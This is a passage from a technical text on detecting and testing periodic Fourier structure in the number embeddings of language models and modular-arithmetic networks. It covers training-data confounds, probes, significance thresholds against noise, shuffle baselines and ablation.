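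Reordering the numbers by a fixed step cannot make the network smooth. Stepping through them by 35 turns frequency 42 into frequency 1, but this works for only one frequency at a time. A smooth ring with five pairs of waves would have frequencies 1 to 5 in its natural order. Two of the network's frequencies are 14 and 42, and 42 is three times 14. Reordering preserves this ratio, and the only two numbers from 1 to 5 with the same ratio are 1 and 3. Frequency 14 would therefore have to become 1, and 28 would become 2, but 28 is not among the key frequencies.

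A plot's appearance does not show whether a wave is a phantom. If PCA recovers the waves of a modular-addition network, plotting a component at one key frequency against a component at another gives a Lissajous curve, just as phantom waves do.

Smooth data on a ring produce slow waves in pairs with equal variance, so finding such pairs does not rule out smoothness as their source. The pairs are more useful for distinguishing a ring from an interval, because no two components of smooth data on an interval have the same frequency. Similar variance alone does not establish a pair. In a random walk, components 20 and 21 explain nearly the same variance, but one completes 10 cycles and the other 10.5. Plotted against each other, they resemble a circle at first, but the shape collapses as the waves drift out of phase. The analyst should check that both components complete the same number of cycles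 and stay a quarter of a cycle apart over the whole range.

PCA can also obscure the pairs when two frequencies are almost equally strong. Many sets of directions then explain the variance almost equally well, and PCA may return components that mix both frequencies. A DFT of the original table avoids this problem in modular addition because each frequency has its own bin.

Smoothness could explain some of the periodic structure found in language models, but not all of it. A wave of period 10 completes 100 cycles over 1,000 numbers. In a random walk of that length, the component with 100 cycles would be the 200th and would explain about 0.0015% of the variance, so smoothness cannot explain a strong peak at period 10, let alone at 5 or 2. It could explain the period-100 circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which completes only one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99. Smooth data, like the trends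 in the DFT discussed earlier, have much of their power at that frequency.

Smoothness can still affect the relative strength of the decimal peaks. Suppose a model arranges the ten last digits smoothly around a ring, so that 3 is closest to 2 and 4. The similarity between numbers then rises again at distances of 10, 20 and 30, and λ(k) is largest at period 10, followed by its harmonics at 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. These waves do repeat along the number line, but their order of strength reflects how smoothly the model arranges the digits.

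## Peaks that come from the training data

English text contains the number 100 far more often than 99 or 101. The high frequency of round numbers in training text leaves a pattern in a language model's number vectors that repeats every ten rows. The resulting peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remain under any sensible change of range or window, because the pattern is in the vectors. But a reader could wrongly take them as evidence that the model keeps track of last digits.

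### Round numbers in ordinary text

In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) examined 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of speech and writing. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. These counts include spelled-out numbers. In a regression over the numbers from 1 to 1 million, multiples of 10 are about 12 times as frequent as other numbers of similar size, and especially round ones such as 50 or 300 are more frequent still. Being a multiple of 5 makes almost no difference by itself.

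A preference for multiples of 10 is enough to produce all the familiar peaks. Suppose that numbers ending in 0 occur a times more than the rest, that numbers ending in 5 occur b times more, and that a is larger than b. Over N rows, where N is a multiple of 10, the DFT of the counts has these heights:

- (N/10)·(a − b) at periods 10, 3.33 and 2
- (N/10)·(a + b) at periods 5 and 2.5

When b = 0, all five peaks are equally tall, as they are for one column of the units-digit lookup. A peak appears at T = 2 even though numbers ending in 2, 4, 6 or 8 are no more common than those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

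The counts probably enter the embedding through the model's predictions. Many models, including those that Fu and colleagues trained, use the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. The score is the dot product of the candidate's vector with the model's current internal vector. The model can therefore favour common numbers simply by giving each number's vector a component that grows with the number's frequency. That component repeats the pattern of the counts even if the model learns nothing else about the numbers.

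### Testing the peaks with a probe

Fu and colleagues tested whether number vectors with these spectral peaks also encode the last digit in a usable form. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each number n from 0 to 999 is a single token with a vector of 1,024 values. They computed the spectrum of these vectors and trained linear probes to predict n mod T from them.

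Guessing gives the right answer half the time at T = 2 but only a tenth of the time at T = 10. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

As a percentage, κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. At T = 10, a κ of 85 means the probe gets about 87% of last digits right. Everything in the next table has clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

| Source of the vectors | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 |
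|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Bare counts of each number, no model | about 0 | about 0 |

The plain LSTM has more power at T = 10 than the transformer, and its spectrum closely resembles that of the counts. Its number vectors therefore seem to contain little beyond how common each number is. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, account for much of the difference, while reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 changes nothing.

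The gap in the table is slightly exaggerated because the transformer used Muon, a newer optimizer, while the LSTM used AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer's κ at T = 10 is 72, so most of the gap remains.

Each probe learns from 900 numbers and is tested on the other 100. This test is necessary because, with 1,024 values per vector, a linear probe can fit almost any labels for 900 numbers, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training numbers would not be informative. Fu and colleagues' evidence that the remainder classes are linearly separable is that the probes also work on new numbers.

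### Why a peak measures the distance between averages

Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's result with the identity mentioned in the chapter on leakage. Let μ_r be the average vector of the numbers with remainder r after division by T, and let μ be the average of all N vectors. If T divides N, each remainder class contains N/T numbers. With a factor of 1/√N in the DFT, the coefficient at frequency ℓ/T is

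F(ℓ/T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n)·e^(−2πiℓn/T), with the sum running over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The wave factor has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder, because adding T to n adds ℓ full turns. Grouping the terms by remainder therefore leaves a sum over the class averages:

F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) Σ μ_r·e^(−2πiℓr/T), with the sum running over r = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

Up to a constant factor, the coefficients of the large table at these frequencies are just the DFT of a small table with T rows, one for each class average. A DFT preserves total squared length apart from a fixed factor, so adding up the power for ℓ = 0 to T − 1 gives (N/T)·Σ|μ_r|². The term for ℓ = 0 is N·|μ|², and subtracting it leaves

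Φ_T = N · (1/T) Σ |μ_r − μ|²,

where Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics. All the remaining power, apart from the constant, comes from differences between numbers in the same class. A spectrum therefore measures how far apart the class averages are. It does not show whether the numbers in each class lie close to their average or overlap with other classes.

A linear probe can sometimes beat chance even if Φ_T is zero, which means that all the class averages coincide, so Fu and colleagues' conclusion that no linear probe can do so is slightly too strong. For example, if rows 0 to 5 have the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the even rows and the odd rows both average zero, so Φ_2 = 0. But a probe that labels negative values even and positive values odd is right for four of the six rows.

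*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing information from vectors, proves that the class averages are equal if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. This includes logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, which would learn nothing from the six numbers. The proof compares a predictor's loss on the real vectors with its loss after replacing every vector by its class average. For a convex loss, the replacement can't increase the loss, and if all the averages are equal, the predictor then gives every number the same output.

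The condition also concerns power of exactly zero, which hardly ever occurs in a real table, so a probe can work well without a visible peak. Suppose one column contains 0.1 for even numbers and −0.1 for odd ones, and 100 other columns contain random noise with a variance of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, parity adds 10 units of power to a bin where the noise contributes about 100, give or take 14. Nobody would see a peak, but a probe that used only the parity column would be right every time.

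### A line of numbers that defeats the probe

For the opposite case, power without a working probe, Fu and colleagues construct an example in one dimension. They write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before it, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

Here are eight numbers with T = 2 and A = 1:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
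| r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| e(n) with B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| e(n) with B = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In both cases the average odd value is 1 higher than the average even value, so Φ_2 = 8 × 0.25 = 2. With B = 0.1, a cut-off at 0.65 separates even from odd perfectly. With B = 2, even and odd values alternate along the line, and no single cut-off classifies more than five of the eight correctly.

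The same holds for more classes, because a linear probe for T classes can divide a line into at most T intervals. If B is larger than (T − 1)·A, every long interval contains the classes in equal numbers, and the accuracy is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N. For 1,000 numbers and T = 10, this bound is 10.9%. Both the construction and the identity require T to divide N.

However, the last row of the table is just the numbers 0 to 7. Whenever B = TA, the construction gives a straight line, which has no peak at T. In general, the bins at T and its harmonics are TA/B times as high as the smooth curve through the bins around them. At T = 10, the proof's condition on B limits that ratio to 1.11, so the peak would be hardly visible in the spectrum.

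Replacing Bm with a single slow wave, B·cos(2πn/N), fixes the example by putting all the unwanted variation into bin 1. The bins around the peaks at T and its harmonics are then empty, but for large B the classes still overlap along the line and the probe still fails.

The proof depends on the periodic part, A, overlapping with the unwanted part, B. It treats both as plain numbers, so they share one dimension. In their web summary of the study, Fu and colleagues instead describe A and B as vectors on independent axes. A probe could then ignore the B axis and recover the remainder perfectly, however large B is.

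In a real embedding, it therefore matters how much the numbers within a class vary in the directions that separate the classes. Fu and colleagues measure this with the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, in the direction where that ratio is largest. For the LSTM at T = 10, the ratio is about a hundredth of the transformer's.

They attribute this to the LSTM's within-class variation, which is thousands of times stronger in some directions than in others. But uneven variation would be harmless if the periodic part lay in directions where the variation is weak. The measured ratio is better evidence because it accounts for the direction of the periodic part.

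### What a low κ can hide

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read out linearly. The transformer's κ is 85 for the last digit but only 64 for n mod 5, although the last digit determines n mod 5. Reducing the last-digit probe's answer mod 5 would give a κ of at least 84.

The identity is a likely explanation. A probe for n mod 5 has to group 3 with 8, and on a circle of period 10 they are on opposite sides, so their average is at the centre. The class averages for n mod 5 depend only on the waves of period 5 and 2.5. A probe for the last digit can also use periods 10, 3.33 and 2.

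A κ below zero can also be informative. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on existing models, and for GPT-2-XL the κ at T = 7 is −13. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 3%, compared with 14% for guessing, though they count such results as chance. The probe probably gives each new number the remainder of numbers with similar vectors. Numbers that differ by 1, 10 or 100 tend to have similar vectors, and none of these differences is a multiple of 7, so the predicted remainder is nearly always wrong.

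In the same eight models, which range from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, every κ for T = 2, 5 and 10 is above 98. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, also reaches 99 at T = 3, 84 at T = 7 and 92 at T = 9. A preference for round decimal numbers can't explain the last three values, because multiples of 10 are spread evenly over the remainders mod 3, 7 and 9. The plain LSTM therefore shows a limit on what peaks can prove, but it isn't typical of language models.

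### Removing one signal at a time

Fu and colleagues also tested which properties of the text produce the peaks and which make the probes work. They kept the transformer and its optimizer fixed and changed either the training text or how much of it the model processed at once.

| Change to the training | κ at T = 10 | Last digits right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers in each isolated segment | 77 | 79% |
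| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 | 75% |
| At most 2 numbers in each isolated segment | 53 | 58% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 | 57% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47 | 53% |
| One number in each isolated segment | 45 | 51% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 | 47% |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | 29 | 36% |
| Every number token resampled | about 0 | about 10% |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 look nearly the same in every row. For the last row, the researchers replaced each number token with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, so a sentence about a year might contain 7. The numbers then differed only in how common they were, and this was enough to produce the peaks.

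Swapping whole number sequences is a milder change because it keeps runs such as 10, 20, 30 intact. It still moves them into unrelated text, and κ falls from 85 to 29. When each segment contains only one number, the surrounding words stay the same but the model can't learn from such runs, and κ is 45. Both the surrounding words and the other numbers therefore contribute to the digit code.

The vectors also encode more than whether a number is round. If they marked only numbers ending in 0 or 5, a probe could identify those two digits and get one more right by guessing it for all other numbers, giving an accuracy of 30% and a κ of 22. Even the model trained on swapped sequences scores higher than that.

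These experiments show that counts alone can produce the peaks, but not that they produce all of the peak in the ordinary transformer. Its vectors have a working code for the last digit, which must contribute power to the same bins. The missing experiment is to draw the number tokens from a uniform distribution. If the counts are responsible, the peaks should then disappear.

Fu and colleagues also further trained both the original model and the resampled one on addition with numbers of up to 6 and 9 digits, and the original learned faster. They suggest that better-separated remainders help with arithmetic. The comparison can't isolate this effect, because the resampled model had also never seen a number in a meaningful context.

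### Peaks from learning to add

Training on addition can produce the same peaks without any text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer cuts into groups of three. Each group of the answer then satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the matching groups of the two inputs and the carry is 0 or 1. The model has to solve a modular addition problem for every group, and its number vectors developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect probes at T = 2, 5 and 10.

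The results depend on the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits led to the usual peaks and working probes, while one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token led to neither. The single-token sums up to 999 described in the chapter on leakage fit this pattern, because they never require the model to wrap around.

Fu and colleagues then changed the number system and repeated six-digit addition in three bases.

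| Base | Remainders that probes recover | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 | at the matching periods |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 | at the matching periods |
| 16 | none of those tested | at arbitrary frequencies |

The comparison of bases 10 and 15 is good evidence that the number system sets the periods. Fu and colleagues' explanation for the failure in base 16 is less convincing. They point out that 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5, so addition in these bases splits into two smaller independent problems, while 16 can't be split into smaller coprime factors. But 113 is prime and can't be split this way either, yet networks trained on addition mod 113 learn clear waves. The lack of a suitable factorization therefore can't be the whole reason for the failure.

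### A frequency set by the order of examples

The order of the training examples can also determine a frequency. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition mod 9,973 with 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all those possible. Each run used the same pairs and starting weights, and only the order of the pairs differed.

| Order of the pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
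|---|---|
| Sorted by a mod 99, then by a, in every pass | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, repeated in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random order in each pass | 0.3% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01%, which is chance |

In the run sorted by a mod 99, the strongest frequency in the embedding was 101 after only three passes. It was also 101 for all six random seeds LeDoux tried, although each seed changed both the starting weights and the selection of pairs. One of those networks stalled at 20–25% accuracy but still peaked at 101.

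The peak is at 101 because the sorting step is 99, and 9,973/99 is 100.7, which rounds to 101. Short runs with steps of 50 and 150 gave peaks at 199 and 66, which are also the nearest whole numbers to 9,973/50 and 9,973/150.

A short calculation suggests why. In the sorted list, a takes the values 0, 99, 198 and so on, with about 30 pairs for each value, so a training batch of 256 pairs covers eight or nine values. A wave of frequency 101 has a period of 98.7, so it completes 1.0026 cycles between one value and the next. All the values of a in a batch therefore have almost the same phase at this frequency, and training on each batch moves the network's vectors for them in similar directions.

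Addition mod 9,973 does not favour frequency 101, since relabelling the numbers can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. The sorting breaks this symmetry because it treats the numbers as ordinary integers. By contrast, He and colleagues trained most of their networks on the complete table of sums and averaged the loss over all of it, so the order of the examples had no effect. In their account, the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns.

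The evidence is weaker for the fixed random order. That network's strongest frequency was 2,205 early in training and 3,234 at the end, and LeDoux attributes these values to the particular order. But the random seed determined both the order and the starting weights, so the run can't separate their effects. The effect of order may also be small in the networks that researchers usually analyze. At p = 97, networks trained on 26.5% of all pairs learned the task whether the order was fixed or constantly reshuffled, and they learned only about 20% faster with the fixed orders.

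### Whether "artifact" is the right word

Fu and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake "statistical artifacts of the training distribution" for learned structure. By the definition used here, peaks that come from the training data are not artifacts, because the vectors contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. "Confound" would be a better word, since the counts could also explain a peak that a reader might attribute to a digit code. The original phrase is still understandable, because the peaks can mislead in the same way as leakage or a false cycle.

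Choosing a better range or window can remove an artifact of the analysis, but only different training text would remove a peak that comes from the counts.

A peak that comes from the training data can still be important. The transformer's working digit code, for example, came from text. The frequency of 101 came from the sorting of the examples, and the network that learned it answers 99.5% of unseen sums correctly. Determining whether a network uses a frequency requires experiments on the running network.

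An analyst can check for the influence of number frequency without retraining a model. The analyst counts how often each number appears in a large body of text similar to the training data, then takes the Fourier transform of the log counts over the same rows as the embedding. If the two spectra have the same peaks, the analyst can fit each embedding column as a linear function of the log count, subtract the fit and transform what remains.

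If a peak remains after the subtraction, it needs another explanation, such as a digit code or a nonlinear effect of how often each number occurs. A peak that shrinks is harder to interpret because numbers ending in 0 are the most common and also share a last digit, so the subtraction removes part of any code for the last digit too.

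## How large a peak must be: thresholds and comparison cases

A table of random numbers also has peaks in its spectrum. Their height depends on how many frequencies and columns the table has and on the shape of the background, so a peak of the same height can be strong evidence in one table and unremarkable in another.

### Peaks in pure noise

A column of 1,000 independent, normally distributed values is white noise, in which every frequency has the same average power, P. In bins 1 to 499, the cosine and sine parts of each coefficient are independent normal variables with equal variance. The power is the sum of their squares, so it follows an exponential distribution, and the power in a given bin exceeds xP with probability e^(−x).

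The median of this distribution is P·ln 2, or 0.69P. The tallest of m bins has an average height of

P·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m),

which is 6.8P for m = 499. A column without any structure thus has a peak of about 9.8 times the median power, and one column in twenty has a peak of more than 13 times the median.

The bin for period 2 has no sine part, so its power fluctuates more. It exceeds 6.8P in 0.9% of random columns, compared with 0.1% for each other bin. In a single column, a false peak is therefore more likely at period 2 (parity) than at any other decimal period.

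Summing the power over d independent columns of equal variance shrinks these fluctuations relative to the mean by a factor of √d, because the total in a bin has mean dP and standard deviation √d·P.

| Independent columns | Average height of the tallest of 499 bins, relative to the median | Height that 5% of random tables exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 13 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
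| 1,024 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

Real columns are correlated, which lowers the effective number of dimensions. If λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal component, the total power fluctuates about as much as it would with

d_eff = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²

independent columns. Suppose one direction holds half the variance of a table with 1,024 columns, and the other directions share the rest equally. Then d_eff is only 4, and the tallest random peak averages 4.6 times the median.

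Fu and colleagues plot embeddings with 1,024 columns on the same median-based scale as the counts of each number, which form a single column. A peak five times the median would be common by chance in a single column, but far beyond what chance would produce with 1,024 independent columns. The peaks in the counts are still convincing because they fall at the periods one would expect from round numbers.

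### A background that rises towards slow waves

White noise is the wrong comparison for most number embeddings, because trends and smoothness put more power into slow waves. A random walk over 1,000 rows with many columns contains no cycle, yet its average power is much higher at long periods than at short ones.

| Period | Power relative to the median |
|---|---|
| 100 | 507 |
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
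| 2 | 0.5 |

If the threshold were five times the median power, every period from 9.8 to 1,000 would pass, including 10. A real parity wave that tripled the power in its bin would fail, because it would reach only 1.5 times the median.

Comparing each bin with its neighbours avoids both errors. In the random walk, bin 100 is about as high as the typical bin between 90 and 110, so it no longer stands out. If the power of one bin in a single column is divided by the average of m neighbours, the ratio exceeds x under noise with probability (1 + x/m)^(−m). With 20 neighbours, the 5% threshold for one bin is 3.2, slightly above the 3.0 that would apply if the background were known exactly. The average should exclude adjacent bins if leakage or a window may have spread the peak into them.

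*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) uses a test of this kind to find neurons that respond to phrases and sentences in six language models. It counts a peak as significant only if its amplitude is higher than those at neighbouring frequencies within 0.5 Hz. Fu and colleagues also define a spike relative to neighbouring frequencies, but they judge it by eye and set no minimum height.

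The slowest waves have too few neighbouring bins to estimate the background from, and the background there changes steeply from one bin to the next. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve to the logarithm of the power, leaving out the bins under test. For a single column, this curve lies at about 56% of the true average power, because the logarithm gives extra weight to very low values. The analyst has to correct for this bias, which almost disappears when the effective number of columns is large.

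### What the criteria in use let through

Nguyen counts a frequency as a key frequency if its norm is more than five times the median norm. This is equivalent to 25 times the median power, which a given bin in one column of white noise exceeds with probability 2^(−25), or about one in 34 million. The rule therefore excludes nearly all white noise, but it can admit frequencies that are strong only because the background slopes. It also fails when more than half of the frequencies are strong, because the median then rises with them. The network at p = 23 in which He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies might have no key frequencies under this rule.

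Sparsity measures summarize the whole spectrum in one number. The Gini coefficient sorts the n norms from the smallest, x_1, to the largest, x_n, and computes

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)·x_i / (n·Σ x_i).

Nguyen appears to calculate the inverse participation ratio as (Σp)²/Σp², where p is the power at each frequency. If k frequencies have equal power and the rest have none, the ratio is k. The next table compares Nguyen's measurements with values calculated for noise, all for 112 rows and 56 frequencies.

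| Table | Gini coefficient | Inverse participation ratio | Frequencies above five times the median norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, 1 column | 0.29 | about 29 | 0 |
| White noise, 128 columns | 0.02 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Random walk, many columns | 0.54 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Multiplication network, counting order | 0.07 | 52.7 | 0 |
| Multiplication network, logarithm order | 0.58 | 4.1 | 4 |

By all three criteria, the random walk looks much like the network in logarithm order. These criteria measure how concentrated the power is, regardless of frequency. The network's peaks are at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56, and the random walk's are at 1 to 5, so the two are easy to tell apart from their spectra but not from their Gini coefficients alone.

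Zhou and colleagues label the ten largest components above a frequency cut-off. Every spectrum has ten largest components, so the label alone means little. If the cut-off is component 50, where they divide slow waves from fast ones, 211 frequencies remain. Ten picked at random would include at least one of the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 in about 22% of cases. They would include all four of the periods the paper emphasizes (10, 5, 2.5 and 2) in about one case in 380,000. Finding all four together is therefore good evidence, though finding a single decimal period is not.

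Kantamneni and Tegmark count a GPT-J neuron as a match if the strongest frequency in its input has a period within 5% of a target period. Together, these tolerances cover 12 of the 99 frequencies, so if the strongest frequency were random for each of their 4,587 selected neurons, about 556 would match. An excess over that number would be meaningful, but the neurons all take input from the same internal vectors. One periodic direction in those vectors can show up in hundreds of neurons, so the neurons are not thousands of independent confirmations.

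Furuta and colleagues introduced two measures for following a network during training:

- Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of cosine and sine components whose norm is more than half that of the largest component of the same kind.
- Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) divides the weaker of the cosine and sine parts at each frequency by the stronger, then averages over frequencies.

A low FFD should indicate a few dominant frequencies, and a low FCR should indicate a bias towards sines or cosines. In the experiments, training on addition lowered the FFD, while training on multiplication left it at 1.0 and lowered the FCR. But 128 columns of white noise also have an FFD of 1.0, so the FFD does not distinguish a network trained on multiplication from a random table.

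The FCR depends on the number of effective dimensions as well as on bias. For white noise, it averages 0.93 with 128 independent columns, 0.76 with eight and 0.44 with one. Training often concentrates an embedding in fewer dimensions, which lowers the FCR even if sines and cosines are equally strong on average. A lower FCR should therefore be compared with the FCR of shuffled copies of the same table.

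### Shuffled rows

Shuffling the rows keeps every vector but destroys the order. The shuffled tables have the same correlations between columns and the same extreme values as the original, so the analyst does not have to estimate d_eff or assume a normal distribution. If B shuffles are made and b of them score at least as high as the real table, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for comparisons with any kind of randomized model. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles, B. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

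A complete shuffle also destroys trends, so a random walk would have much more power at low frequencies than its shuffled copies, even though it has no cycle. To test the short decimal periods, the analyst can shuffle the numbers only within each block of ten, so that 40 to 49 are reordered among themselves. The block averages stay the same, which preserves most of the slow background. This test does not work for a period of 100, because a cycle that long lies mostly in the block averages.

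(Kantamneni and Tegmark also shuffled the numbers before fitting their helix, but they used the result in a test of the running model, which belongs to the next chapter.)

### Untrained networks and other seeds

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons* argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because many methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

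In one experiment, researchers used linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of the network with random weights, probes on the trained layers did not do significantly better than probes on these copies.

An untrained network is a weak baseline for an embedding table, because its vectors are usually independent random numbers, which have a white-noise spectrum. The comparison is more useful for later layers. In another experiment, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of a small language model, randomized all the layers after them and tried to predict the coordinates of places from the vectors for their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the outputs of the last random layer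 still explained 38%. Most of what a probe found in the late layers could therefore have come directly from the embeddings.

The same design would suit periodic features. If a peak at period 10 is as strong after random layers as after trained ones, the trained layers have passed it on from their input. Only a stronger peak after the trained layers would suggest that they build or strengthen it.

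A random rotation of the vectors, another comparison the paper suggests, does not work for total power. Rotating all the vectors together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so the total power in each bin does not change. Rotation does change the spectra of individual neurons and spectra that average magnitudes over columns.

Training with several random seeds shows whether a peak is an accident of one run. Which features should recur depends on the task. In modular addition, only the number of key frequencies should be roughly the same across seeds, and the frequencies themselves can differ. Two networks that each picked five of 56 frequencies at random would have 0.45 frequencies in common on average, so one shared frequency could easily be chance.

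When Fu and colleagues trained networks on sums that fit into one token, the peaks changed with the seed and the optimizer. With AdamW, the network generalized with one seed but not the other, so a single run would have been misleading. However, a peak that recurs in every run can still come from leakage, a trend or the training text, since these are the same for all seeds.

### Tokens that are not numbers

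If a peak reflects something about numbers, it should be absent from other tokens. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested this with eight language models from three families. They applied PCA and then a Fourier transform to the number embeddings and ranked the frequencies by strength. For each pair of models, they divided the number of frequencies in both top-63 lists by the number in either, and got 100% every time. They then repeated the analysis with 1,000 random word pieces found in all the models' vocabularies.

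The random pieces also had more power at a handful of frequencies, but their power was spread much more evenly than that of the numbers. Agreement between models was lower for random pieces than for numbers at k = 63, but higher beyond about the top 250 frequencies.

Štefánik and colleagues suspect that their choice of pieces is responsible, because only common pieces appear in several vocabularies. This can't be the whole explanation, since the result of a Fourier transform also depends on the order of the pieces. If they listed the pieces in vocabulary order, which in many tokenizers runs roughly from common to rare, the gradual decline in how often pieces are used would favour slow waves.

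They chose 63 because it was the largest useful cut-off that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score is partly a product of the choice. Chance is still not a plausible explanation, since two random rankings of 500 frequencies would overlap by only about 7% on average at that cut-off. A shared background is more plausible, because the slowest waves would be strongest in any set of smooth tables. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show that all 63 frequencies are meaningful.

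A stricter comparison would replace each number with a word that is equally common in the training text and keep the order the same. The words would have the same pattern of token counts as the numbers but no numerical meaning. If they produced an equally tall peak at period 10, the token counts would be enough to explain the peak.

### Counting the comparisons

A threshold meant for a single test gives too many false positives when it is applied across many layers, neurons and periods. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each. Testing every neuron at four periods takes about 1.8 million tests, and at the 5% level about 92,000 of them would find a significant peak in pure noise.

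The *Dead Salmons* paper shows the effect on a small scale. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights and correlated each principal component of each layer with the sentences' sentiment. Many of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they did not expect the results to survive such a correction.

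Two corrections are common. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. For the 1.8 million tests in GPT-J, a neuron's power at a given period would have to reach 17 times the average, or 25 times the median. Power is the square of the norm, so 25 times the median power happens to match Nguyen's rule of five times the median norm.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported peaks. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than 0.05·i/m, where i is its place in the list. It accepts that result and all those before it. This suits a search for many periodic neurons, where a few mistakes do little harm. *HFTP* applies a correction of this type to its peaks.

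Shuffling can correct for the whole search at once. As with trial orders, the analyst repeats every analysis choice on each shuffled table and records the tallest peak relative to its background. A peak in the real data counts only if it is higher, by the same measure, than 95% of these maxima. Applying the same shuffle to all neurons accounts for their shared inputs.

Naming the periods in advance lowers the threshold for a significant peak. In one column of white noise, with Bonferroni's correction, a peak must reach 9.2 times the average power if the analyst searches 499 bins, but only 4.1 times if the analyst tests three bins chosen beforehand. Periods 2, 5 and 10 qualify as chosen beforehand because the decimal system is a reason to test them before anyone looks at a spectrum. A period of 2.5 or 3.33 also qualifies if the analyst has predicted a code for the last digit, but not if the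 analyst picked it because it was the next peak in the plot.

A tiny peak can pass all these tests if the table has many columns. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,024 independent columns, a bin only 15% above a flat background would be significant even after correcting for a search of the whole spectrum, yet it would hold about 0.2% of the variance. Researchers who report a peak should therefore give its share of the variance as well as its p-value.

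## Testing whether the model uses a frequency

To test whether a network uses a frequency found in its vectors, researchers change those vectors while the network runs and measure how its answers change. In an ablation, they remove a component. In activation patching, they replace a whole vector with one from another run or one predicted by a formula.

### Removing waves by projection

Suppose a column holds the values 5, 1, 3 and 3 in rows 0 to 3. Its average is 3, its even rows average 4 and its odd rows average 2, so the column contains a wave of period 2 with an amplitude of 1.

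| Row n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Wave of period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Column without the wave | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average and wave only | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The same method works for a whole table E. Let the columns of F be the waves being tested, each scaled to length 1 and at right angles to the others. The part of E made up of these waves is F·Fᵀ·E. An analyst can keep only this part, usually together with the column averages, or subtract it, which leaves E − F·Fᵀ·E. The waves are sufficient for the task if the network still works with only them, and necessary if it fails without them.

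This method requires the vectors for all the numbers at once. The alternative is to remove directions from one vector at a time. In modular addition, the part of a number's vector that belongs to one frequency is C·cos(wa) + S·sin(wa), which always lies in the plane of C and S. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) removes such a subspace from a vector x with the formula

x′ = x − B·Bᵀ·(x − μ),

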